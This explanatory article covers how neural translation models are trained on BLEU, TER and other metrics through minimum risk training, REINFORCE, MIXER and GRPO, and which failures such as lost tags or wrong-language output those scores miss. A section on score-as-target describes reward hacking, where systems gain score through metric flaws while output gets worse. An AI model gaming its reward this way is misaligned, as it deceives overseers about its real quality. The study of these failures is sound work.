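# Training translation models on BLEU or TER, and the failures those scores miss

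## What do BLEU and TER measure?

BLEU and TER are automatic scores that compare a computer program's translation with a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts the word sequences the two share, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the program's version into the human one. Researchers devised both scores in the 2000s to compare translation systems. Developers now also use them as training targets, adjusting a system to raise its BLEU or lower its TER. A system trained this way can go wrong in any respect that the score leaves out or barely reflects. Its translations may be too long or too short, damage markup (tags, placeholders and similar code that must survive translation intact), or come out in the wrong language. Whether such a failure affects the score depends mostly on how the score is calculated.

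### Output and reference

A neural translation model writes its output one word at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the source text and the words already written. Srivastava, Shukla and Tiwari (2018), in *Machine Translation*, give the probability of a whole translation y of a source x as the product of its words' probabilities, P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × …, and the system looks for a y that makes this product large. A segment, usually a sentence, is the unit that a system translates and an evaluator scores at one time. A reference is a human translation of that segment. It is the only standard of correctness behind BLEU and TER, since neither calculation uses the source text.

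Human ratings remain the standard for judging every automatic translation score, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) observed that a human evaluation could take weeks or months and required labour that could not be reused, while developers needed to check the effects of daily changes to their systems. It proposed an automatic "understudy" for the human judges (the name stands for bilingual evaluation understudy), on the premise that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of BLEU and TER come from this use of closeness to one person's wording as a substitute for quality.

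### How BLEU works

BLEU is based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, a program counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output to get the n-gram precision, pₙ. Plain precision can be high for a bad translation, which Papineni and colleagues illustrated with an output consisting of the word "the" seven times. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", all seven words count as matches. They therefore clipped the count, so that an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision drops from 7/7 to 2/7.

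BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision falls steeply as n grows, so in an ordinary average the single words would outweigh the longer sequences. Papineni and colleagues tried other maximum lengths and found that four agreed best with human ratings, though three and five did about as well.

Precision alone also favours very short output. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a system that outputs only "of the", where every word and the one word pair match a reference. The remedy is the brevity penalty, a factor that depends on the output length c and the reference length r:

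BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

If the output is "of the" and the reference has 16 words, the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009. Output that is too long gets no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower the precisions. The score runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test corpus. The program totals the matches and the n-grams over all segments before dividing, and the lengths c and r are also totals. When a segment has several references, the length of the one closest in length to the candidate is added to r. In their test, even a human translator scored only 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, so a BLEU score means little without knowing which references were used.

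### How TER works

TER, translation edit rate, measures distance instead of overlap. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined it as the smallest number of edits that turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference (the average length, if there are several references):

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / reference words

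Insertions, deletions and substitutions each affect a single word. A shift moves a block of consecutive words to another place and counts as one edit, regardless of the block's length or how far it moves. Snover and colleagues called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Finding the minimum number of edits is computationally intractable when shifts are allowed, so the program approximates it. It repeatedly picks the shift that most reduces the remaining edits, and when no shift reduces them further, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions exactly.

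A lower TER is better, and a perfect match scores 0. An empty output scores 1, since every reference word must be inserted. TER has no upper limit. An output of thirty unrelated words, scored against a ten-word reference, needs ten substitutions and twenty deletions, which gives a TER of 3. Overlong output can therefore score worse than no output, which matters for output length when a model is trained on TER.

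### One sentence through both scores

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on Monday after a long debate", and a system produces "on Monday the committee rejected the new budget after a long debate". Both have 12 words. One word is wrong, and one phrase has moved.

| n | n-grams in the output | Matches | Matching sequences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | every word except "rejected" | 11/12 |
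| 2 | 11 | 7 | on Monday; the committee; the new; new budget; after a; a long; long debate | 7/11 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | the new budget; after a long; a long debate | 3/10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | after a long debate | 1/9 |

The product of the precisions is 7/360, and its fourth root is 0.373. The translation and the reference are the same length, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.373. For TER, one shift moves "on Monday" to after "budget", and one substitution changes "rejected" to "approved". Two edits divided by 12 words give a TER of 0.167. Without shifts, the moved phrase alone would require four edits, two deletions and two insertions.

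Neither BLEU nor TER reflects that the moved phrase is harmless while the wrong word reverses the sentence's meaning. If the system had written "passed", a correct translation, instead of "rejected", every count above would be the same.

A fully correct paraphrase can score much worse. The sentence "on Monday the panel passed the new budget following lengthy discussion" shares with the reference six of its 11 words, three of its 10 word pairs, one of its nine three-word sequences and none of its eight four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is zero because BLEU uses the geometric mean of these four proportions, and the last is zero. Its TER is 7/12 = 0.583, from one shift, five substitutions and one insertion. That is more than three times the TER of the sentence that reported the opposite outcome.

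That last result is why BLEU on a single sentence needs smoothing, a rule that replaces a zero precision with a small positive number. Papineni and colleagues noted that their mean was harsh when a precision was zero, but they expected this to be extremely rare in a corpus of reasonable size. It is common in single sentences. SacreBLEU, the standard program for computing BLEU, by default counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used this setting to score individual segments at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. With this setting, the paraphrase gets a four-word precision of 1/16, a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 12/11) = 0.913, and a BLEU of 0.168. Another common rule adds one to both the matches and the totals for n of 2 and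 above, and gives the same sentence 0.235. Sentence-level BLEU therefore depends partly on the smoothing rule, which is awkward for training because each sampled output usually needs its own score.

Snover and colleagues estimated how much of a TER score comes from differences in wording alone. They asked annotators to edit a system's output into a fluent sentence with the right meaning, changing as little as possible, and then used the edited sentence as the reference. The edit rate fell from 49.6% against four ordinary references to 33.5%, so about a third of the original edits were due to differences from the available references rather than translation errors. The gap would presumably be wider with a single reference, which is the norm today.

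### Scores that compare something other than words

The score chrF compares sequences of one to six characters instead of whole words, so "budgets" still gets most of the credit for "budget". This helps with heavily inflected languages. Besides precision, chrF uses recall, the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output. The usual version is chrF = 5PR / (4P + R), where P and R are precision and recall averaged over the six lengths. This formula gives recall more weight. A variant, chrF++, also compares single words and word pairs.

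Learned metrics replace counting with a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT uses the output and the reference. COMET-22, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, also uses the source text. MetricX-25's developers trained Google's large language model Gemma 3 on ratings from WMT rounds between 2015 and 2023. Quality estimation (QE) systems score a translation from the source and the output, without a reference; CometKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET. Some QE systems need no special training. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompt a general-purpose language model to rate each translation and report that this approach has gained ground in recent WMT competitions. Learned metrics have blind spots too, but they can treat "passed" as a fair substitute for "approved".

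### How far researchers still trust BLEU

Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of ten native English speakers, and 0.96 for ten native Chinese speakers (1 means a perfect linear relationship, 0 means none). Each figure comes from five data points, three commercial systems and two human translators, and the humans scored far above the machines. Correlations were much lower for single sentences. Snover and colleagues took 200 outputs from two Arabic–English systems and found that BLEU with one reference correlated with human ratings at 0.325, and TER at 0.390. Their two sets of human judgments correlated with each other at only 0.478, so noise in the ratings explains part of these low correlations. Even so, both scores are a weak guide to the quality of single sentences, which is the level at which training usually applies them.

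Recent findings conflict, partly because studies average scores at different levels. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of 0.94 for BLEU and 0.97 for chrF++, and proposes minimum usability thresholds for both. The evaluation covered 168 sentence pairs, but the reported significance levels would fit correlations over about seven averaged points. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compares individual translations. In that comparison, MetricX and COMET agreed best with the human judges, while BLEU did little better than chance from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately well in the other direction.

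In the WMT results of 2025, chrF and BLEU agreed with human ratings more closely than COMET-22 did. Lavie and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.672 for chrF, 0.657 for BLEU and 0.624 for COMET-22, averaged over 14 language pairs and over comparisons of whole systems and of single segments. They called the strength of the old metrics surprising and did not claim to have explained it, though they pointed to harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages than in earlier years. One round is not enough to conclude that BLEU is the better metric, but the result is evidence against treating it as obsolete.

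BLEU is still in use, but it is no longer the only standard measure. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, notes that until recently virtually all papers in the field reported BLEU as their main measure, and still finds it useful despite its known limits. TER is still used to estimate editing work, as in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), which uses COMET as a proxy for human judgment. Some developers now build their own evaluators. *Hy-MT3* (2026) rates its translation models with a rubric-based evaluator validated on data from the 2026 WMT round. Human checks on all these scores are often missing. *Pearmut* (2026) classified 108 translation papers from three major 2025 conferences and judged that 81 needed human evaluation, but only 26 had any.

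### When the score becomes the target

A reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is measured rather than by doing the task better. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how early systems trained on word-overlap scores learned to produce text that scored well but did not read fluently, and connects this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same effect can occur without training if a system generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric scores highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic rankings might favour systems that choose outputs this way, and deferred to the human evaluation still to come.

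A flaw counts as reward hacking only if it raises the system's reward. A system that loses a tag because its reward doesn't depend on tags isn't reward hacking, and the problem may need a different fix. So it helps to ask why the score misses a given failure.

BLEU and TER cannot measure anything that is removed from the text before scoring. Papineni and colleagues converted all text to a single case before counting, so a translation entirely in capitals scored the same as a properly capitalised one. Snover and colleagues counted wrong capitals as edits, and the BLEU settings at WMT25 also distinguished case. Whether capitalisation affects the score therefore depends on how the text is prepared, not on the formula. The same is true of markup. If an evaluation script strips the tags from output and reference before scoring, a translation gets the same score whether it kept every tag or lost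 them all. Training on those scores puts no direct pressure on the model to keep or drop tags, and what happens to them is a side effect of whatever else it learns.

If the tags stay in the text during scoring, losing one changes the scores only slightly. Suppose a 40-word reference includes one tag, counted as a word, and an output matches it except that the tag is missing from the middle. TER is 1/40, or 0.025, and BLEU is 0.934. An output that keeps the tag but replaces one ordinary word in the middle with a good synonym gets the same scores to three decimal places. Training therefore penalizes the two outputs almost equally, although the first may break a web page and the second is fine. Because harmless differences of wording occur in nearly every sentence, the penalty for a lost tag is hard to distinguish from the penalties for those differences.

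Averaging also hides rare failures that are obvious in individual segments. Suppose that a system with a BLEU of 40 on a thousand segments of equal length starts to produce ten of them in the wrong language, at the right length but with no matching words. Each of the ten now scores close to zero by itself, but each pooled precision falls by only about 1%, and BLEU drops from 40 to 39.6. An improvement of about 1% in the other 990 segments would cancel the loss, and the reported score would not change. Papineni and colleagues relied on this averaging to make BLEU dependable, since the errors of single-sentence scores average out over a large corpus. Training that scores segments one at a time does receive the low scores if wrong-language outputs appear among the samples, but people who read only the corpus score miss them.

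## How is a translation model trained on a metric?

Developers normally train a translation model on human translations first, then continue training it with a loss or reward computed from BLEU, TER or another score. A score such as BLEU comes from counting words, so it has no useful derivative, and the several methods for this second stage all have to work around that.

### Two complaints about likelihood training

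The ordinary way is likelihood training, which raises the probability of each next word of the reference. For a source x and a reference with the words y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

L = −log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x, y₁) − log P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term depends smoothly on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A program can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

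Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) made two criticisms of this procedure in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They called the first exposure bias. During training, the network predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, but in use it predicts from its own previous output. After one mistake, it has to continue from a beginning unlike those it was trained on, and the errors accumulate.

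The second complaint is that the loss is computed on single words, while BLEU and TER are computed on whole sentences or corpora. Take the earlier reference, "the committee approved the new budget on Monday after a long debate". A translation that moves "on Monday" to the front and changes nothing else has a TER of 1/12, because one shift repairs it. Likelihood training does not reward this translation. At the first position, it raises the probability of "the" at the expense of every other word, including "on".

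Feeding the network some of its own words during training addresses only the first complaint. Ranzato and colleagues discuss an earlier method of this kind, Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes replaces a reference word in the network's input with the network's own prediction. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the reference. The method therefore trains the network to write "walk" a second time, which a loss on the whole sentence would not do.

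Differentiating BLEU doesn't give such a loss, however, because the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the word probabilities but usually leaves the chosen words, and hence the score, unchanged. Where the output does change, the score jumps.

### The origin in statistical translation

Training on the metric predates neural translation. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, argued that likelihood is only loosely related to translation quality on new text, and that systems often do better if training takes the final evaluation score into account. The statistical systems of the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as an estimate of fluency. Minimum error rate training sets those weights. According to Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training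 for Statistical Machine Translation*, it computes exactly how the error on a given set of candidates varies with the weights and picks the weights that give the lowest error.

This works because the model is linear in its weights. As one weight changes, each candidate's total moves along a straight line, so the top candidate changes only where two lines cross, and the program can check every such point. A neural network is not linear in its parameters and has far too many of them for this search.

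### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the error of the single best translation with an average over all the translations the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The average changes smoothly with the parameters even though the score of each translation is fixed. They called this average loss the risk:

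R(θ) = Σ P(y|x; θ) × Δ(y, y*)

Here θ stands for the parameters, y* is the reference, Δ is the loss of a translation y compared with the reference, and the sum runs over all possible translations of x. Training tries to minimize the total risk over all source sentences. By default, Δ was the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. It can also be TER, though the choice of loss can affect the length of the outputs.

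Shen and colleagues illustrated the calculation with a source sentence that has only three possible translations. Four models assign different probabilities to these candidates. The best possible loss is −1.0, the negative of a perfect score.

| | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second candidate | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
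| Third candidate | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

For Model 1, the risk is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.50. This model ranks the candidates in reverse order. Model 3 ranks them correctly, but Model 4 has a lower risk because it gives more probability to the best candidate. The risk would reach −1.0 if that candidate had all the probability. Minimising risk therefore pushes a model towards a few high-scoring translations even after it ranks the candidates correctly.

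The gradient follows from a rule of calculus: the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Applied to the risk, this gives

∂R/∂θ = Σ P(y|x; θ) × Δ(y, y*) × ∂ log P(y|x; θ)/∂θ

The program runs the scoring script on each translation and multiplies the gradient of the model's log-probability by the resulting loss. It never differentiates the scoring script, so any function that returns a number will work.

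The three candidates also show that whether training promotes a translation depends on the alternatives. Suppose that training could adjust a separate raw score for each candidate, and that the model converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax. The derivative of the risk with respect to a candidate's raw score is then its probability times the difference between its loss and the risk. For Model 1 this gives 0.2 × (−1.0 + 0.5) = −0.1 for the first candidate, +0.1 for the second and 0 for the third. A step that lowers the risk therefore raises the first candidate's raw score, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. In Model 2 the risk is already −0.61, so the third candidate is now worse than average, although its loss is the same as before. Its derivative is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055, so the step lowers its raw score.

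### From three candidates to a hundred

A real model has too many possible translations to list. Shen and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 words for two of their three language pairs, which allows more than 10⁸⁹ different strings of 20 words. They therefore computed the risk over a small sampled set, in these steps:

1. Put the reference into the candidate set.
2. Sample 100 translations from the current model, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities, until the sentence ends or reaches a length limit.
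3. Remove duplicates.
4. Score every remaining candidate against the reference.
5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 over the set, and use them to compute the risk and its gradient.

Removing duplicates often leaves fewer than 100 sampled candidates, because a model that gives one translation a high probability samples it repeatedly. Shen and colleagues considered it inefficient to force the program to find 100 different translations, so they did not. On their validation data, BLEU rose with the number of samples up to 100, but using 200 usually brought no significant gain and took more memory.

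The rescaling in the last step includes an adjustable exponent α, which controls how sharply the weights differ:

Q(y|x) = P(y|x)^α / Σ P(y′|x)^α

The sum here runs over the sampled set. The exponent α matters because the probabilities of whole sentences differ enormously. If one candidate has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ and another e⁻³⁰, the first is about 485 million times as likely, and without the exponent the second would have practically no weight. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.005, which shrinks the ratio to e^0.1, or about 1.1, so the two candidates count almost equally. An α of 0.1 reduced BLEU dramatically, and 0.0001 also did worse than 0.005.

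With the rescaled weights, the gradient for one source sentence becomes

α × Σ Q(y|x) × (Δ(y, y*) − average loss of the set) × ∂ log P(y|x)/∂θ

where the average is also weighted by Q. Each candidate is again measured against the others in its set. The reference has the best possible loss, so whenever the set contains anything worse, the update pushes the reference's probability up. That part of the update works in the same direction as likelihood training, although the rest of it depends on the samples.

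Shen and colleagues started minimum risk training (MRT) from the best model that likelihood training had produced. They noted that MRT could start from a random model but took much longer to converge. The extra sampling and scoring also slows training. On the same cluster of 20 graphics processors, likelihood training processed 20,000 batches of sentences in an hour, while MRT processed 13,000. They reported large gains in BLEU.

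### REINFORCE and its baseline

Ranzato and colleagues reached a similar objective from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. In translation, each action is the choice of the next word, and the reward arrives when the sentence is complete. The translation model is the policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, and the gradient of the expected reward is the policy gradient. If the reward is the negative of the loss Δ, maximising the expected reward is the same as minimising the risk.

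REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates this gradient from a single sampled translation per source sentence. It changes the parameters in proportion to

(r − b) × ∂ log P(y|x)/∂θ

where r is the reward of the sampled translation and b is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect. Without the baseline, the update is the one that likelihood training would make if the sampled translation were the reference, multiplied by the reward. With a baseline, the update makes the sampled words more likely if they scored better than expected and less likely if they scored worse.

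In the three-candidate example, the rewards are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, and Model 1 samples the second candidate, the worst of the three, half the time. Without a baseline, the reward of 0.3 is positive, so the update makes that candidate more likely. Over many samples, updates from the better candidates outweigh this, but single updates are very noisy. With a baseline of 0.5, the model's average reward, the second candidate gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the update makes it less likely. The average update to the first candidate's raw score is 0.10 in both cases, but the baseline reduces the variance from 0.123 to 0.023. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and a constant reward therefore has no gradient.

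Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline by training a small linear model to predict the final reward from the network's internal state at each word. Others have used a larger model or the average reward of several samples. Researchers disagree on how much a learned baseline helps. *RL in NMT*, a critical blog post on Heidelberg University's website, points out that one large study found no benefit from it, while earlier work had found one.

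Wu, Tian and colleagues ran that study, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), and also compared two ways of producing the translation to be scored. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each word and extends only those. Random sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities. It produces more varied translations that are worse on average, but training with it gave final BLEU scores 0.16 to 0.28 points higher than beam search did over three language directions. This result helps explain why later methods also use sampling.

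REINFORCE also gives every word of a translation the same reward. If a sampled sentence has eleven good words and one bad one, the update pushes all twelve the same way. Wu and colleagues tried to fix this with reward shaping, which rewards each word by the change in BLEU it causes in the partial sentence. With random sampling, reward shaping changed the final BLEU by 0.02 points or less.

### MIXER: starting from likelihood training

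REINFORCE fails if the model starts from random parameters. With some 10,000 words to choose from at each position, an untrained network almost never samples a translation with a useful reward. Ranzato and colleagues never got such a run to converge in a reasonable time. They explained the difficulty using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step. Perplexity is close to 10,000 for a random network and about 50 for a good one on their data.

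Their remedy, MIXER, moves from likelihood training to REINFORCE in stages. The network first trains on references alone. Then, in every sentence, REINFORCE trains the last two or three words while likelihood training still covers the rest. After several passes through the data, REINFORCE also takes over the two or three words before those, and this repeats until it covers the whole sentence. Early on, the network therefore has to continue from its own words only for a short stretch, and the reference words before that stretch help it continue well.

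Wu and colleagues used a simpler mixture. They started REINFORCE from a model that had finished likelihood training, and could add the likelihood and REINFORCE objectives with fixed weights so that the references still influenced every update.

MRT and REINFORCE therefore share an objective but estimate it differently. MRT scores up to 100 sampled translations of the same source together with the reference, and uses the average score of that set as its baseline. REINFORCE in MIXER scores one translation, never includes the reference among the candidates, and needs a separate prediction as its baseline. However, REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the true expected reward, while MRT optimises a substitute that depends on the sampled set and on α. According to *RL in NMT*, the single sample comes from the original setting of reinforcement learning, where a program can't go back and try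 another action. A developer who has the reference can score as many alternatives as the hardware allows, so translation doesn't require the limit of one sample.

### GRPO for language models

These methods returned on a larger scale with large language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a model on mathematics problems. PPO, the usual algorithm at the time, requires a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. GRPO drops this network and uses the average reward of a group of outputs as the baseline, much as MRT did with its candidate set.

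For each source text, the program samples a group of G translations and scores each one. It then computes an advantage for each translation i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four sampled translations have BLEU scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every word in a translation gets that translation's advantage. If the scores were 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training less sensitive to the scale of the metric, but a BLEU difference of 0.001 can then push the model as hard as a difference of 0.1.

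The objective to maximise, in the form given by Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the translation's current probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it. (*DeepSeekMath* computes a separate ratio for each word or word fragment.) Clipping matters when the program takes several training steps with the same samples. If ε is 0.2 and a translation has a positive advantage, raising its probability more than 20% above the original value brings no further gain in the objective. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability more than 20% below the original value. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update for each batch of samples, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

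The last term, the KL penalty, compares the current model with a frozen reference model (unrelated to the reference translation), usually the one from which training started. For an output whose probability is π under the current model and π₀ under the frozen one, the penalty is π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed, 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. A larger weight β keeps the model closer to the frozen one. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and groups of 64.

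Feng and colleagues sampled eight translations per source and used BLEU, the learned metric CometKiwi, or the sum of the two as the quality reward. They set β to 0 because the penalty limited the length of the responses, which included reasoning before the translation. In their comparison, translation quality improved about as much with the penalty as without it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, uses the penalty to keep its model close to the version trained on human examples. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) trains a legal translation model with chrF directly as the quality reward, since chrF already lies between 0 and 1. GRPO can also be used without reference translations. *Mending the Holes* (2026) applies it to source texts that have none, using a reward that needs only the source and the output.

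GRPO stops working if the translations in a group are too alike. When they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term still affects the update, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Omnilingual MT* had this problem with a model that had already been trained on examples and whose samples varied little. It switched to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with groups of 64. As *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes it for mathematics, DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and has separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability. The standard version omits the KL penalty, so *Omnilingual MT* had to restore it. When the training instructions followed narrow templates, the model improved on similar texts but generalised poorly. More varied instructions solved this.

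### What the optimiser has to go on

In all of these methods, the metric affects training only through the number it returns for each sampled output. Ranzato and colleagues found in a summarisation experiment that the resulting improvement can be narrow. They trained one model on BLEU and another on ROUGE-2, which measures the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains, using the same texts and references for both. The model trained on BLEU reached a BLEU score of 9.32. The one trained on ROUGE-2 reached only 5.80, below the 8.16 of ordinary likelihood training.

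The same limit applies to the earlier example, where a sentence with a missing tag scored the same as one with a harmless synonym. If both appear in a GRPO group, they get the same advantage. Changing the group size, the clipping limits or the baseline can't separate them, because the difference is already lost when the metric computes their scores.

The optimiser also learns directly only from outputs that the model already produces. If a model answers in the wrong language once in a thousand samples, about 0.8% of groups of eight samples will contain such an output, as will about 6% of groups of 64. In all other groups there is nothing to penalise, even if the metric would have given the failure a score of zero. A failure that occurs every time is harder to correct. If a model always drops a certain kind of tag, none of its samples shows the correct behaviour, so a reward for keeping the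 tag has nothing to reinforce. MRT is a partial exception because it always includes the reference among its candidates, and the reference would contain the tag if the training data did.

All translations depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one sampled translation more likely also shifts the probabilities of many others that were never sampled or scored. The KL penalty limits these shifts by penalizing any departure from the starting model, useful or harmful. Mixing in likelihood training limits them by pulling the model back towards human translations. Without either, only the size and number of the updates limit how far the model can drift in ways that the metric does not measure.

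## Do translations improve when the score does?

Training on BLEU usually raises BLEU, but its effect on human judgments is less consistent. In two early experiments, people rated translations produced before and after such training. Raters clearly preferred the new translations in one experiment, but ratings barely changed in the other. The model's initial quality seems to explain part of the difference.

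### Two early human evaluations

Shen and colleagues obtained very large gains from minimum risk training (MRT). On five Chinese–English test sets, it raised corpus BLEU by 5.23 to 7.20 points over likelihood training, with the largest gain from 33.73 to 40.93. TER, which was not used in training, fell by 6 to 8 points.

BLEU rose much less for two other language pairs, from 29.88 to 31.30 for English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. Chinese is less closely related to English than French or German is, so sentence-level training may have more to correct. The Chinese–English test sentences also had four references each, while the others had one. The second reason probably concerns measurement more than training, since the training data paired each source sentence with a single translation. Four references give every output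 more chances to match, which can enlarge a difference in BLEU even if quality differs no more.

For Chinese–English, two people also compared the old and new translations of 100 randomly chosen test sentences without knowing which system produced which. The first judged the likelihood model's translation worse in 54 cases, equal in 24 and better in 22. The second gave 53, 22 and 25. If the two systems were equally good, a split as uneven as 54 to 22 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. So the improvement was real for these sentences. Shen and colleagues did not run this comparison for the two language pairs with small gains.

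Their starting model also left a lot of room for improvement. It scored 30.70 on the validation data, below the 32.74 of Moses, an older statistical system. Some of its errors were serious. Where the reference had "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants", it wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant". After MRT, it wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants".

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) applied the same idea to a much stronger system. Google first trained the model on likelihood, then used reinforcement learning with a small likelihood term for stability. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences. It pools all sequences of one to four words, computes their precision and recall against the reference, and takes the smaller of the two. For English–French, reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of single models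 from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

Human raters then scored 500 English–French examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural translations came from sets of eight models working together.

| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
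| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Google's researchers offered three possible reasons why the ratings did not rise: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. In the table, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59 between the phrase-based system and the first neural one. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would raise the rating by roughly 0.14. Depending on how much individual ratings vary, 500 examples may be too few to detect a difference that small, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The result discouraged Google enough that it left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data.

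Google could also get some of its BLEU gain without further training, by changing how it searched for translations. A search for the most probable translation tends to return short ones, so Google adjusted for length and for how much of the source the translation covers. On the development data, these adjustments raised the likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4, but the model trained with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. This reduced the advantage of reinforcement learning from 1.7 points to 0.8.

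The two human evaluations are compatible. Raters noticed an improvement when BLEU rose by five to seven points from a weak start, but not when it rose by less than one point from a strong start. Small gains from a strong start became more common as ordinary systems improved. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, concluded that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on newer architectures trained with back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. The survey cites the 2018 study by Wu and colleagues, who were more positive, reporting that reinforcement learning could still improve systems trained with such additional text. They also claimed the best result at the time on a standard Chinese–English test.

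### Hallucinations on unfamiliar text

Translations can also change in ways readers would notice while BLEU changes only slightly. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied hallucinations, which they defined as translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They trained German–English models only on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts, IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native speakers of German rated a sample of the translations, including 500 per model from the non-medical domains.

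| Training | BLEU, medical | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| The same, then MRT | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then MRT | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Label smoothing is a variant of likelihood training that keeps the model from assigning too much probability to any one word. MRT made almost no difference to BLEU on medical texts, where only 1–2% of the likelihood models' translations were hallucinations. In the other domains, it reduced hallucinations by a statistically significant six or seven percentage points. For the German sentence meaning "We found him", a likelihood-trained model produced "Do not pass it", and the MRT model produced "We have found it".

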